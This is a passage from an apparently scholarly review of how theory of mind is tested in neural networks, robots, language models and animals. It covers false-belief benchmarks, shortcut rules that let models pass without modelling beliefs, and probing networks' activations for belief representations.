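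These results come from small feedforward networks, which have no recurrent memory. Michelson and colleagues expect recurrent networks or transformers to handle sequences of events better. They also consider a more direct training signal, such as a rival telling the player what it had believed, but note that a module might still fail in new situations.

Their test sets also don't separate a rival that is right because it saw everything from one that is right by luck. If the treats swap places twice behind the wall, they end up where the rival last saw them, so its belief is true even though it missed both swaps. A player that assumes any rival that missed a move is wrong would misjudge this one. Michelson and colleagues plan to test such cases separately, because children's performance on them develops differently from their performance on false-belief tests.

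## What happens when the tests move to 3D worlds and robots?

In Standoff, every box, treat and wall has its own square, so checking whether the rival can see means looking for the wall in a few known places. An observer that works from camera images has to find the agent and the objects in the pixels, then work out from their positions what the agent can see. If the camera is at eye level, a wall may also hide part of the scene from the observer. And because movement is continuous, the observer can't assign probabilities to a short list of next moves.

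An agent can behave differently in two scenes whose images look almost the same. Suppose an agent is four metres from some food, with a block one metre wide halfway between them. If the centre of the block is 60 centimetres to the left of the agent's line of sight to the food, the agent can see the food past the block's edge. If someone pushes the block 20 centimetres to the right, it hides the food.

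### A robot with a blocked view

In *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021) trained a network to predict a real robot's behaviour from pictures. The robot moved around a small arena containing green circles, which served as food, and sometimes a red block. It followed fixed programs instead of a learned policy. It had no camera of its own, so a computer drew a line from the robot to each circle and checked whether the block blocked the line.

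The observer received one 64-by-64-pixel image from an overhead camera and had to produce another, showing the robot's whole path as a dark smear and the eaten food erased. Nobody told it which pixels were food or that the robot had a line of sight. In the first experiment, the robot had four behaviours. In three of them, it went to the food in a straight line, with one bend or in a zigzag, and the input image also showed the first half of the path. In the fourth, it went straight to the food unless the block hid the food, in which case it stayed put. Chen and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the predicted path came within one robot's width of the food. Excluding the 6.65 per cent of cases that the automatic scoring couldn't judge, the observer succeeded 98.5 per cent of the time.

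Their "false belief test" used two pieces of food and one block. The robot always went to the nearest food it could see. When the block hid the nearest piece, the robot went to the other one, although the observer could see both from above. Chen and colleagues compared two sets of training scenes:

| Training scenes | Success when the nearest food was visible | Success when it was hidden |
|---|---|---|
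| Nearest food always visible | 97.3% | 56.8% |
| Half visible, half hidden | 98.2% | 100% |

Like the Standoff networks that trained only with fully informed rivals, the first observer trained on scenes that gave no evidence that the robot's view mattered. Once the training scenes included hidden food, the observer learned to account for what the robot could see. When the researchers moved the block from the nearer food to the farther one, its prediction changed accordingly. Its predictions held up when the objects changed size, but got worse when the researchers shifted the colours of the food and the block 40 per cent of the way towards each other, and failed at 60 per cent.

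The test measures perspective taking more than false belief. The robot didn't know about the hidden food because it never saw it, and nothing moved after the robot had looked. The observer also predicted the outcome from the opening scene alone, so it didn't have to keep track of earlier events, which a Sally-Anne test requires. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) nevertheless take the result to suggest some theory-of-mind ability. In their own work they use "false belief" even more loosely, to mean a person's low trust in a robot that gives advice in a simulated card game. Chen and colleagues more cautiously call visual prediction a possible precursor to theory of mind.

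### Benchmarks based on infant studies

Two benchmarks published in 2021 use the violation-of-expectation method. In both, the observer first watches an agent behave consistently during a familiarisation phase. A test phase then shows the agent doing something that either fits that behaviour or doesn't. The observer passes if its surprise is greater when the agent's action doesn't fit.

In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) show simple shapes moving around a gridworld, seen from above. They also made a 3D version but tested their models on the flat one. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials and one test. In the preference task, for example, an agent repeatedly goes to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same place. The objects then trade places. An observer that has learned which object the agent likes should expect the agent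 to go to that object's new location. The surprising ending, in which the agent goes to the old location and finds the other object, looks more like the earlier trials, so an observer that only matches visual patterns will wrongly expect it.

The other tasks test whether the observer expects different agents to have different preferences, expects an agent to settle for its second choice when walls enclose its first, and understands that an agent fetches a key only when it needs to remove a barrier. The last task tests whether the observer expects efficient paths only from agents that have behaved efficiently before.

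Gandhi and colleagues trained three networks on thousands of simpler episodes. Two learned to predict the agent's actions and one learned to predict the next video frame. All three summarised the familiarisation trials in an embedding, as ToMnet does. The researchers measured surprise as the largest prediction error during a test trial. Chance was 50 per cent. On the preference task, two networks scored about 48 per cent because they tended to predict that the agent would go to the closer object. The other scored 26 per cent because it had learned where the agent went instead of what it wanted. All three scored over 99 per cent on one of the tests of efficient movement, but two of them expected efficient movement almost as much from agents that had previously taken pointless detours.

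*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of 3D animations in which a sphere, cone or cube jumps over walls, climbs ramps and crosses gaps to reach objects. Its four scenarios cover preferences, efficient action, hidden obstacles and trade-offs between reward and effort. In the trade-off scenario, an agent crosses a medium-sized obstacle to reach one object but gives up on the other at the same difficulty. The observer should then expect the agent to choose the first object when both are available.

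The researchers compared ToMnet-G, an extension of ToMnet that learns to predict the agent's path, with a Bayesian model called BIPaCK. BIPaCK reconstructs the scene in a physics simulator, proposes values for how much the agent likes each object and how much effort each movement takes, and plans the path an agent with those values would take. It gives more weight to values whose paths resemble those in the familiarisation videos. It then uses the weighted values to predict the path in the test, and measures surprise as the distance between the predicted and actual paths.

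Accuracy is the proportion of pairs in which the surprising video received the higher rating:

| Training | People | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios and trial types | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| One type of trial left out, then tested | – | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| One whole scenario left out, then tested | – | 0.71 | 0.94 |

ToMnet-G matched people on familiar kinds of trial, but much of that ability didn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. In one type of trial, the surprising agent passes through a wall. When the researchers left this type out of training, ToMnet-G scored 0.05, meaning it almost always rated walking through the wall as less surprising than going around it. BIPaCK avoided this mistake because its designers had built in the rule that walls are solid.

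However, these scores are little evidence of how well the models see in 3D, because for the main results Shu and colleagues gave both models the true positions and sizes of everything in the scene. They also note that BIPaCK depends on an accurate reconstruction of the scene, which may not be available outside a simulation. Gandhi and colleagues had expected that a Bayesian approach of this kind would be hard to extend to their own benchmark, but *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) later presented a model designed for it.

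Neither benchmark tests false belief. In AGENT's hidden-obstacle scenario, a screen hides part of the agent's path from the observer, but the agent knows what is there. In the main version of the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, everything is in view. Gandhi and colleagues say it tests intentions, not perceptions or beliefs, and suggest building a benchmark for those next. Shu and colleagues point out that children understand the concepts in AGENT before they can pass a false-belief test.

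### Correcting a person's mistake

More recent tests put the subject in a simulated home and require it to do something useful. Most subjects are now language models, or vision-language models, which take images as well as text. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes a task called false-belief correction, which adds an ending to the Sally-Anne story. In one example, Alice puts an apple on the table and leaves the kitchen. While she is away, David moves it to the fridge. Alice comes back and walks around, apparently searching. The model, acting as a household robot, watches this and has to help her.

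The model must write down what it saw, what it and Alice believe, what it wants and intends, and what it decides to do. It then lists its actions. In this example, it should walk to the fridge, open it, pick up the apple and walk to Alice. In some examples, the camera doesn't show where the object went, and the correct response is to tell the person that the object has moved. The benchmark has 390 examples of this task and 200 in which the model has to infer an unstated goal, such as finding a candle in a power cut.

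One of the scores is the share of the reference actions that appear in the model's list. A model that only walked to the fridge and opened it would get two out of four, or 50 per cent. Across both tasks, GPT-4o scored 2.9 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.5 per cent. But people scored only 26.3 per cent, so many sensible plans must score badly because they differ from the reference. Some models scored zero because they gave commands the simulator can't carry out, such as "scan", so their scores don't show how well they understand beliefs. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are well behind the current generation of models.

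Zhang and colleagues raised the score of a small open model from 0.2 to 10.5 per cent by training it on annotated examples, and to 15.4 per cent by adding reinforcement learning. They calculated the reward by comparing each stage of the model's output, including the stage about beliefs, with human annotations. Labash and colleagues trained their subordinate agent without such labels.

A correct action in MindPower is also weak evidence that the model has attributed a false belief. Fetching the apple helps Alice whether she thinks it is on the table or doesn't know where it is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can misread the start of the scene and still act correctly if it identifies where the object ended up. Their prompt includes a worked example in which David looks for a mug that Mia has put in the dishwasher, so a model could copy the pattern. The model's written statement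 about Alice's belief is more informative, but Zhang and colleagues score it by its similarity to the annotators' wording.

### Answering questions and acting on the answers

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "literal" theory of mind, the ability to report what others know, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to act on it. A person who knows that a colleague missed a meeting but forgets to pass on what was decided shows the first without the second. The paper measures both with 300 tasks in a 3D household. Usually two or three agents, all run by the same kind of language model, have to put certain objects in place and leave certain doors open or closed. Each agent has private information and some rooms it can't enter, and can send only a few messages.

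The functional measure is whether every physical part of the goal is true when the episode ends. For the literal measure, each agent then answers questions such as what agent 2 would report about whether cabinet 31 is open. Juneja and colleagues write these questions in terms of an operator *K*, where *K*ₐ(φ) means that agent *a* knows φ because it has seen it or received a message about it. Operators can be nested, so

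*K*₀(*K*₁(the bowl is on the table))

means that agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows where the bowl is. The tasks go up to three levels.

Each model attempted every task three times. On the hard half of the benchmark, none of the seven models completed a single task in all three attempts, which gives the headline functional score of 0.0 per cent. The headline literal score of 45.0 per cent is an average over single attempts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Averaging the published scores of the seven models in the same way for both measures gives:

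| Hard tasks | Functional | Literal |
|---|---|---|
| Average over single attempts | 5.2% | 45.0% |
| Success in all three attempts | 0.0% | 16.4% |

The models were still much better at answering than at acting. But the zero adds little to the 5.2 per cent, because a model with a 5 per cent chance of completing each task would complete a given task three times in a row only about once in 8,000, if its attempts were independent. The sample also seems small. Juneja and colleagues describe 150 tasks in each half, but the models' overall percentages for succeeding in all three attempts are multiples of 2.5, including 12.5 and 37.5, which are possible with 40 tasks but not with 150.

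The gap between answering belief questions and completing tasks mostly disappears on the standard half. Five of the seven models did at least as well at acting as at answering, though two of those five had incomplete runs in which missing attempts counted as failures. Gemini Flash, the best at acting, completed 42.5 per cent of single attempts and answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly. The way the researchers generated the tasks may explain the difference between the halves. A program wrote new tasks using earlier ones as examples. For the hard half, 90 per cent of those examples were tasks that leading models had failed, compared with 80 per cent for the standard half. This made the hard tasks harder to complete, but nothing in the process made the belief questions harder, and the models answered more of them correctly than on the standard half. The hard half shows that a model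 can answer belief questions fairly well and still fail at the task, but the size of the gap depends partly on how the tasks were chosen.

In one failed episode, agent 0 knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43 but spent the early turns on its own jobs. Agent 1, who didn't know the right cabinet, guessed cabinet 40 and told agent 2 to put the frame there. By the time agent 0 sent the correct number, agent 2 had put the frame on the wrong cabinet and the episode was nearly over. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failed episodes and attributed 37 to similar breakdowns, including messages sent to agents who couldn't receive them and requests to partners who couldn't enter the room. They had discarded tasks that agents couldn't complete even with all the private information, so difficulty acting in the simulator is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

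The task score can't show whether agent 0 failed to realise that its partners lacked the number, or realised this and planned badly. EnactToM is also mostly about who knows something and who doesn't, rather than false belief in particular. Agent 1's guess may have left it with a false belief about the cabinet, but the benchmark doesn't score whether any agent noticed.

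## Can the tests be passed without modelling beliefs?

The language models in EnactToM could often answer questions about what their partners knew, yet failed at tasks that depended on that knowledge. Conversely, an agent can make the right choice in a false-belief test without attributing a belief to anyone, and psychologists who study animals have argued for decades about how to tell when this has happened.

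### The logical problem

Beliefs can't be seen, so a child who works out that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket must infer this from visible facts: Sally put the marble there, left the room, and was still away when Anne moved it. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, and later Penn and Povinelli argued that any cue that lets a subject infer a belief also lets it predict the behaviour directly, a difficulty known as the logical problem.

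Suppose a subject does use beliefs. It infers Sally's belief *b* from the visible cues *c*, so *b* = *g*(*c*), and predicts her action *a* from the belief, so *a* = *h*(*b*). Together, the two steps give

*a* = *h*(*g*(*c*))

which is a rule for getting from cues to actions. Another subject could have learned that rule as a single step, by watching where people go when they come back into a room. It would make the same prediction in every trial, so running more trials with the same kinds of cue wouldn't separate the two subjects.

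The argument shows only that these experiments can't rule out the possibility that chimpanzees rely on behaviour rules, not that they actually do. Povinelli and Vonk suggest that most people accept the richer explanation by default because we habitually treat certain behaviours as signs of a theory of mind.

The two subjects may still behave differently in a new situation. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* gives the example of a behaviour rule that a person will approach an item if her eyes are open and her body is turned towards it. This rule fails when she stands behind dark glass. A subject that has only the rule will still expect her to approach, while one that thinks about what she can see has a reason to doubt it.

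### Scrub jays and stress

Sceptics can explain almost any result if they can invent a new behaviour rule for each one. Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012) accepted this criticism in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’* and tried to explain several findings about scrub jays with a single mechanism.

Scrub jays bury food and dig it up later. If another jay was watching, they often move the food once they are alone, as if they realised the onlooker knew where it was. Van der Vaart and colleagues simulated a bird that does the same, although it can't attribute knowledge to others and doesn't remember whether anyone was watching. It remembers where it has buried and recovered food, and these memories get stronger with repetition and fade with time. It also has a stress level, and the more stressed it is, the more it buries.

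An onlooker stresses the simulated bird, so it keeps moving its worms around during the first session. Hours later, it remembers burying food in many places, some of which are now empty. It digs in those places, finds nothing, becomes more stressed and starts burying again.

In simulations of two published experiments, the virtual birds, like the real jays, moved more of their worms after being watched than after being alone, and more after a dominant bird had watched than after a subordinate one had. They also matched the jays in moving a larger share of the worms in the tray nearer the onlooker. The model's one learned rule is to bury food far from other birds, so the near tray holds fewer worms and the bird more often digs there without finding any. The researchers had set three adjustable parameters to make the virtual birds match the real ones, so the match is weaker evidence than a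 successful prediction would be. But the same three values had to work in both experiments, and the results depended only mildly on them.

Van der Vaart and colleagues claim only that these results don't require a theory of mind, not that scrub jays lack one. If stress drives burying, as their model assumes, any source of stress should increase it, including theft. Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested this with eight jays. The birds buried peanuts in a tray, which the experimenters then emptied while the birds couldn't see. When the birds got the tray back, along with a new tray and 40 more peanuts, they buried no more than in a control condition where the returned tray had never held any food (p = 0.73). They apparently noticed the theft, because they put a smaller share of the new peanuts in the robbed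 tray than in the control tray.

In another experiment, the same jays buried peanuts in one tray during two sessions, one with an onlooker and one in private. They later retrieved a larger proportion of the peanuts they had buried in front of the onlooker. The stress model can't easily explain this, because a bird that fails to find food should rebury whatever is nearby, no matter who saw it buried. However, the difference in retrieval (p = 0.031) was significant only because Thom and Clayton used a one-tailed test. They also didn't measure how often the birds moved each peanut during the first session, which is where the model's explanation begins. Still, their results make it unlikely that stress alone explains the birds' behaviour.

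The simulation showed that the original findings fit both explanations, and it took a new experiment to compare them. The same approach works for neural networks.

### Distance in ToMnet's gridworld

ToMnet may have learned about distance instead of belief. Each agent it observed saw a square window centred on itself, and Rabinowitz and colleagues do not describe walls as blocking the view within it. Whether an agent could see a swap therefore depended only on how far away the swap was. An observer could pass the test with the rule "changes more than two squares away do not affect the agent's next action". The observer would have to remember the old layout to predict what the agent would have done if nothing had moved, but it wouldn't need to represent what the agent sees or believes.

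This rule predicts the main result, that a distant swap doesn't affect the next move. A looser version, in which changes matter less the farther away they are, also explains why the effect of a swap on ToMnet's predictions declines gradually with distance. An observer that was unsure how far the agents could see would also predict a gradual decline, but all the agents in that experiment had the same field of view.

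The rule can also explain ToMnet's success after training without swaps. Even when nothing moves, an agent's next step tends to depend more on what is beside it than on what is far away, so an observer could learn to discount distant changes.

The best reply is that in mixed populations ToMnet adjusted its predictions to how far each agent could see, which a single cut-off can't explain. But ToMnet could have inferred just a distance for each agent. If an agent turns towards objects from four squares away, ToMnet can give it a cut-off of four. This cut-off matches how far the agent can see only because nothing else limits its view. ToMnet's predictions of the agents' reported beliefs have the same weakness, since a change outside an agent's field of view doesn't affect those reports either.

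A test could separate the two explanations by varying distance and visibility independently. Imagine agents that can see right across the maze unless a wall is in the way:

| Where the swap happens | Can the agent see it? | Prediction from distance | Prediction from belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares away, in the open | Yes | Next move changes | Next move changes |
| Two squares away, behind a wall | No | Next move changes | No change |
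| Six squares away, in the open | Yes | No change | Next move changes |
| Six squares away, behind a wall | No | No change | No change |

Rabinowitz and colleagues do not report a test like this, which would have required new agents. The observer's training would also have to leave out nearby swaps behind walls, or the observer could learn the answer from examples. Chen and colleagues' robot experiment gives some reason to expect failure, since their observer did poorly with hidden food unless its training had included hidden food. ToMnet might do better because its agents at least had a limited view during training. Passing would rule out the distance rule, but ToMnet might still rely on whether a straight line from the agent to the change crosses a wall.

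### Narrow tasks

In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue that shortcuts could explain many results in this field. They suggest that Nguyen and Gonzalez's observer, like ToMnet, may have used some combination of positions and distances. They also criticise Labash and colleagues' subordinate task, which three of them had worked on, because positions and orientations are enough to solve it. In repeated games, an agent can do well by copying the other player's last move (tit-for-tat). When three agents have to cover three landmarks, their starting positions may determine who goes where. Aru and colleagues stress that these are potential shortcuts and that they have not shown that any network used them.

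Some of these shortcuts are closer to the intended ability than others. Tit-for-tat ignores what the other player wants or knows. The subordinate's calculation always gives the right answer about what the dominant can see when there are no obstacles, so it would only prove to be a shortcut in a gridworld with walls.

Aru and colleagues think the underlying problem is that no task requires theory of mind as such. Researchers can train a network to play Go on Go itself, but to train theory of mind they have to pick a task that seems to need it. The network then learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be theory of mind. Children, by contrast, don't learn theory of mind by repeatedly taking the Sally-Anne test, which measures what they have learned elsewhere.

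Aru and colleagues recommend training agents in open-ended environments such as XLand, which offer a wide range of cooperative and competitive games. They also want researchers to look inside the network for representations of other agents, then remove the part of the network that holds them and test whether the agent can still do the task. They don't expect theory of mind to emerge from varied experience alone. Infants have an innate tendency to attend to faces and eyes, and language seems to be crucial for the later stages of development, so networks may need equivalents of both.

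Varied training makes any single trick less useful, but it also makes it harder to know what an agent has practised. A false-belief test might resemble something an agent has already learned to handle in an environment like XLand. Psychologists face the same difficulty when they test chimpanzees.

People also take shortcuts in theory-of-mind tasks. According to Aru and colleagues, adults fall back on automatic responses and general knowledge when another task occupies their attention. A network that takes a shortcut in one test might therefore still be capable of modelling beliefs, as people are.

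### Rewarding the right answer

The best evidence that training on theory-of-mind tasks can reward shortcuts comes from language models. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Hi-ToM, a set of stories in which characters come and go while objects move. The questions go up to fourth-order beliefs, such as where A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks the beans are. The trained model answered more than 95 per cent of third- and fourth-order questions correctly but only 89.5 per cent of first- and second-order ones, and its written reasoning was incoherent.

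The researchers found a simple rule that explained this. The rule's answer is always where the object was when the first character named in the question left. This is right for 95 per cent of all the questions and 99 per cent of the third- and fourth-order ones.

But the rule gets some questions about nested belief wrong. Suppose Anne leaves while the marble is in the basket. Sally sees someone move it to the box, and then leaves too. Where does Sally think Anne thinks the marble is? The answer is the basket, because Sally knows that Anne missed the move. The rule gives the box, because that is where the marble was when Sally left. The rule fails on only one in twenty Hi-ToM questions, so a model loses little reward by using it.

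Zhong and colleagues then checked eight datasets for shortcuts. They had a language model read a sample of questions and propose simple rules, then tested each rule on other questions from the same dataset. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether superficial features, such as answer length, predicted which answer was correct.

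Four of the eight datasets had shortcuts: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi. Llama-3.1-8B's improvement on ToMi from reinforcement learning may therefore be partly due to shortcuts. Questions about beliefs were more vulnerable to shortcuts than questions about intentions, because a model can often answer belief questions just by tracking where things were at some point in the story.

What a model learns from such a dataset may not help it much elsewhere. When Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM, its accuracy on that dataset rose from 62.0 to 94.3 per cent. Its accuracy on Hi-ToM, which it had not trained on, fell from 43.6 to 35.3 per cent. Supervised training had almost the same effect. Hi-ToM has shortcuts of its own, so the fall doesn't directly measure a loss of theory of mind, but training on ExploreToM did not help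 the model with a similar kind of story.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, had already found that training made the harder questions in Hi-ToM easier than the simple ones. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on first-, second- and third-order questions and left out the fourth order:

| Order of belief | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
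|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Second | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| Third | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| Fourth (not in training) | 34.2% | 94.2% |

A model that followed each character's belief should find the questions harder as they add characters. The rule that Zhong and colleagues found uses only the first character, so extra characters don't make it harder to apply. Someone who saw only the fourth-order results could therefore mistake them for very good generalisation.

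Sarangi and Salam also trained models on every combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, and tested them on OpenToM, which they had not used in training. The seven trained models scored between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent, compared with 59.2 per cent for the original model. Sarangi and Salam conclude that small models learn the statistical patterns of their training data instead of a general theory of mind.

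However, Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in all three of those training sets, so the data may be at fault. When they trained the same model on datasets where they had found none, reinforcement learning produced better results than supervised training, provided the model wrote out its reasoning first. On OpenToM, for example, the model scored 89.1 per cent after reinforcement learning and 83.1 per cent after supervised training. Reinforcement learning also produced better results on unfamiliar datasets. The training sets that appeared free of shortcuts may still contain some that the audit missed, since Zhong and colleagues estimate that language models find about 80 per cent of the simple ones.

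### When a rule amounts to a model of belief

A subject that uses enough rules in a sufficiently organised way may already have something like a model of belief. The psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed looking for an intervening variable, a single internal state that many cues can change and that affects many responses. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* calls this the closest thing to a proposal both sides of the debate could accept.

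Suppose a subordinate can infer that a dominant knows where some food is from any of four cues: the dominant was facing the food, stood at an open window, was there when someone hid it, or has just come from that spot. The dominant's knowledge affects three of the subordinate's decisions: whether to go for the food, how fast to go, and whether to hide it somewhere else. Connecting every cue directly to every decision takes 4 × 3 = 12 links, while connecting them through one intermediate variable takes only 4 + 3 = 7. If the subordinate with this variable then learns a fifth cue, it needs one new link instead of three, and all three decisions change together. An experimenter can test for such a variable by teaching the subject a new cue in connection with one decision and checking whether it affects the others.

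A sceptic can reply that the variable may stand for something visible, such as an unobstructed line between the dominant's eyes and the food. The subject would then have grouped several cues without any concept of knowledge. This reply is harder to maintain for false beliefs, because the variable would have to record, separately for each rival, a place where the food no longer is, long after the cues have disappeared. The sceptic could still call it a record of where each rival last faced the food. But if that record guided all the same decisions as a belief, it is unclear what it would lack that a belief has.

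Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2025) offer another reply, suggesting that an agent with limited resources may do better to track what others know than what they believe. Suppose there are three rivals, five treats and ten boxes. To track knowledge, the agent needs 15 yes-or-no entries, one for each pair of rival and treat. If a rival knows where a treat is, the agent can take the location from its own memory. To track beliefs, the agent needs 15 entries with 11 possible values each (one of the ten boxes or "no idea").

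Tracking what another agent believes, and not only what it knows, is useful only when that agent is wrong, which may be rare, as it was in ToMnet's gridworld. An agent that tracks only knowledge would fail many false-belief tests, but it would still be modelling other minds. It may have had too little to gain from tracking beliefs as well.

### Controls for particular shortcuts

An experimenter can't exclude every possible behaviour rule, because there is always one that fits the results. But a well-chosen control can exclude a specific rule:

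| Possible shortcut | Control |
|---|---|
| Always choose the first hiding place | Let the other agent see the move |
| Assume that anyone who missed the move will go to the wrong place | Add a third, empty container, or secretly move the object away and back |
| Respond only to what a rival can see now | Use the same final scene after different histories |
| Ignore distant changes | Hide a nearby change behind a wall |
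| Read a rival's gaze or posture | Keep the rival out of sight, as in the experiment with ravens |
| Exploit patterns in the questions | Check how well simple rules do on the same questions |

The opaque-visor test is a more general control for rules about gaze. The subject first tries on two visors that look the same from the outside except for their colour. It can see through the blue one but not the red one. It then has to predict or exploit the behaviour of someone wearing one of the visors. The subject has never watched anyone wear them, so it can't have learned how people in red visors behave. The wearer's posture and position are the same whichever visor they have on. The only useful information is the subject's own experience of being unable to see through the red visor, which it has to apply to another individual.

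The subject may have learned only that a red visor gets in the way of doing things, and so expect it to hinder others too. Even this explanation requires the subject to generalise from itself to others, which an ordinary rule about gaze does not. Animals don't always do this. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that dogs did not apply their experience with unfamiliar barriers to what others could see.

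A version for reinforcement-learning agents could use two coloured curtains, with the one that blocks the view chosen at random in each episode. The agent would first look through both curtains, then compete for food with a rival that had been standing behind one of them when the food moved. No fixed rule about colours would work, but an agent rewarded over thousands of these episodes could learn a rule linking its own view through a curtain to the rival's next move. The test would then be another training task. To prevent this, the designers could train the agent with curtains and rivals separately and combine them only in the test.

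## How could one find a belief model inside the network?

Controls like the opaque visor rule out particular shortcuts, but the experimenter's only evidence is still the subject's choices. With a neural network, the experimenter can also record every internal activation and change any of them while the network runs. Aru and colleagues recommended doing this to look for representations of other agents.

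Suppose a network competes with Sally for the marble, and a researcher claims that the network represents her belief that the marble is in the basket. If so, the researcher should be able to read "basket" from the network's activations, and the network should store this separately from its own information that the marble is in the box. Changing only the stored "basket" to "box" should make the network act as it would if Sally had seen the marble being moved.

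### What a probe can establish

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a variable from a network's activations, while the network itself stays the same. A linear probe gives each possible answer *k* a score

*l*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*

where *g* is the list of activations and *w*ₖ is a list of weights learned for that answer. The answer with the highest score wins. Researchers often prefer linear probes because a more powerful classifier might work out the answer for itself from information the network had never put together.

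An accurate probe shows that the information is in the network, but not that the network uses it. Some of the subordinates that Labash and colleagues trained had the information they needed about the dominant but didn't use it well.

The probe may also have memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a safeguard called the control task, which *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) cites in explaining its own checks. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, for example by tossing a coin to label each maze layout "basket" or "box". If the probe scores 95 per cent on Sally's belief and 90 per cent on the coin tosses, it is good at memorising, and the first score means little. A score of 55 per cent on the coin tosses would make the 95 per cent much more convincing. Researchers can also train the probe on the network's raw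 input to see whether the network has made the variable easier to read.

A probe for beliefs may also pick up the network's own representation of the world instead of Sally's belief. If Sally's belief is true in nine trials out of ten, a probe that reads only the marble's location will be right 90 per cent of the time but will fail every false-belief trial, so researchers have to report the two kinds of trial separately. Using only false-belief trials doesn't help, because with two containers a probe could read the marble's location and output the other container. The same probe, with the same weights, has to be right about both true and false beliefs.

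Probing in this sense means reading a network's activations, so asking it questions doesn't count. *ToM2Vec* (2026), for example, gives a Sally-Anne test to an agent that has watched two players in the cooking game *Overcooked*. The test asks the agent where one player will look for ingredients that the other has moved.

### Reading other agents' goals

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) probed agents trained by reward. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. They received more reward when every landmark had an agent nearby, so each agent did better if it could tell where the others were going.

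The researchers recorded 4,000 episodes after training. For each of the 25 time steps, they trained a linear probe to predict, from one agent's activations, which landmark another agent would end up covering. They held out a quarter of the episodes to test the probes.

Their first results were misleadingly good because agents trained in the standard way had developed favourite landmarks. One agent went to the same landmark in 99 per cent of the episodes in which the team covered all three, so a probe could predict its goal almost perfectly by always giving the same answer. The researchers therefore retrained the agents, shuffling their order in every episode so that none could rely on a particular partner's habits.

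With these agents, probes on the first hidden layer were right 50 to 70 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for guessing. Probes on the raw observations and on the second hidden layer did worse, and probes on the agent's own actions did no better than guessing. Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to make information about the others' goals more explicit.

However, the first layer turns the 14 input numbers into 128 nonlinear combinations of them, and a linear probe can often do better on this larger set even if the network's weights are random. Matiisen and colleagues do not report a comparison with an untrained network, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from learning.

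The agents also had no memory and observed each other's positions but not their velocities, so they could not tell which way another agent was heading. The probes performed above chance at the first time step, before any agent had moved. The activations may therefore have encoded which agent was best placed for which landmark, much as Aru and colleagues later suggested.

The experiment did not test beliefs. Every agent could see all the landmarks, none of them moved, and an agent without memory couldn't have kept track of what another had seen earlier. The researchers didn't change any activations, so they could not show that the information about goals affected what the agents did.

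### Two views of the same story

A study of language models went further, and its method would also work for other networks. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for separate representations of what a character believes and what is actually true. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement that the jug contains either oat milk or almond milk. This gives four combinations:

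| Noor | Statement | True in fact? | True according to Noor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the swap | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Saw the swap | Oat milk | No | No |
| Missed the swap | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| Missed the swap | Oat milk | No | Yes |

The last two columns agree in exactly half of these four cases, so a probe that only reads what is true will be at chance on Noor's belief. Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B, a small language model. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one word to another. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was actually true. Most were at chance on the character's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80 per cent accuracy.

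The model must have somehow combined two signals, one for whether the statement was true and one for whether Noor saw the swap, before the probe read that group. A linear probe only adds up weighted signals, so if the group had held these two separately, the probe could have got at most three of the four cases right, or 75 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations of the most informative heads in various directions while the model answered questions about what the characters believed. As a control, they pushed the activations in random directions.

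| Change to the activations | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "true according to the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true in fact" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "true according to the character, false in fact" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The direction for the character's belief had no useful effect on its own. The last direction, which contrasted the two views, doubled the model's accuracy on false-belief stories. It also helped with questions about what the character would do next, even when the researchers had found it using questions about belief.

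It is less clear that these edits changed a belief. The researchers pushed in the same direction in every story, whatever the character believed, and a general tendency to choose the untrue answer would also raise accuracy on false-belief stories and lower it on true-belief ones. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, false-belief accuracy rose from 47 to 74 per cent, but the share of stories it got right in both versions rose only from 37 to 38 per cent. A more specific test would change Noor's represented belief from oat to almond and check whether the answer changes to match.

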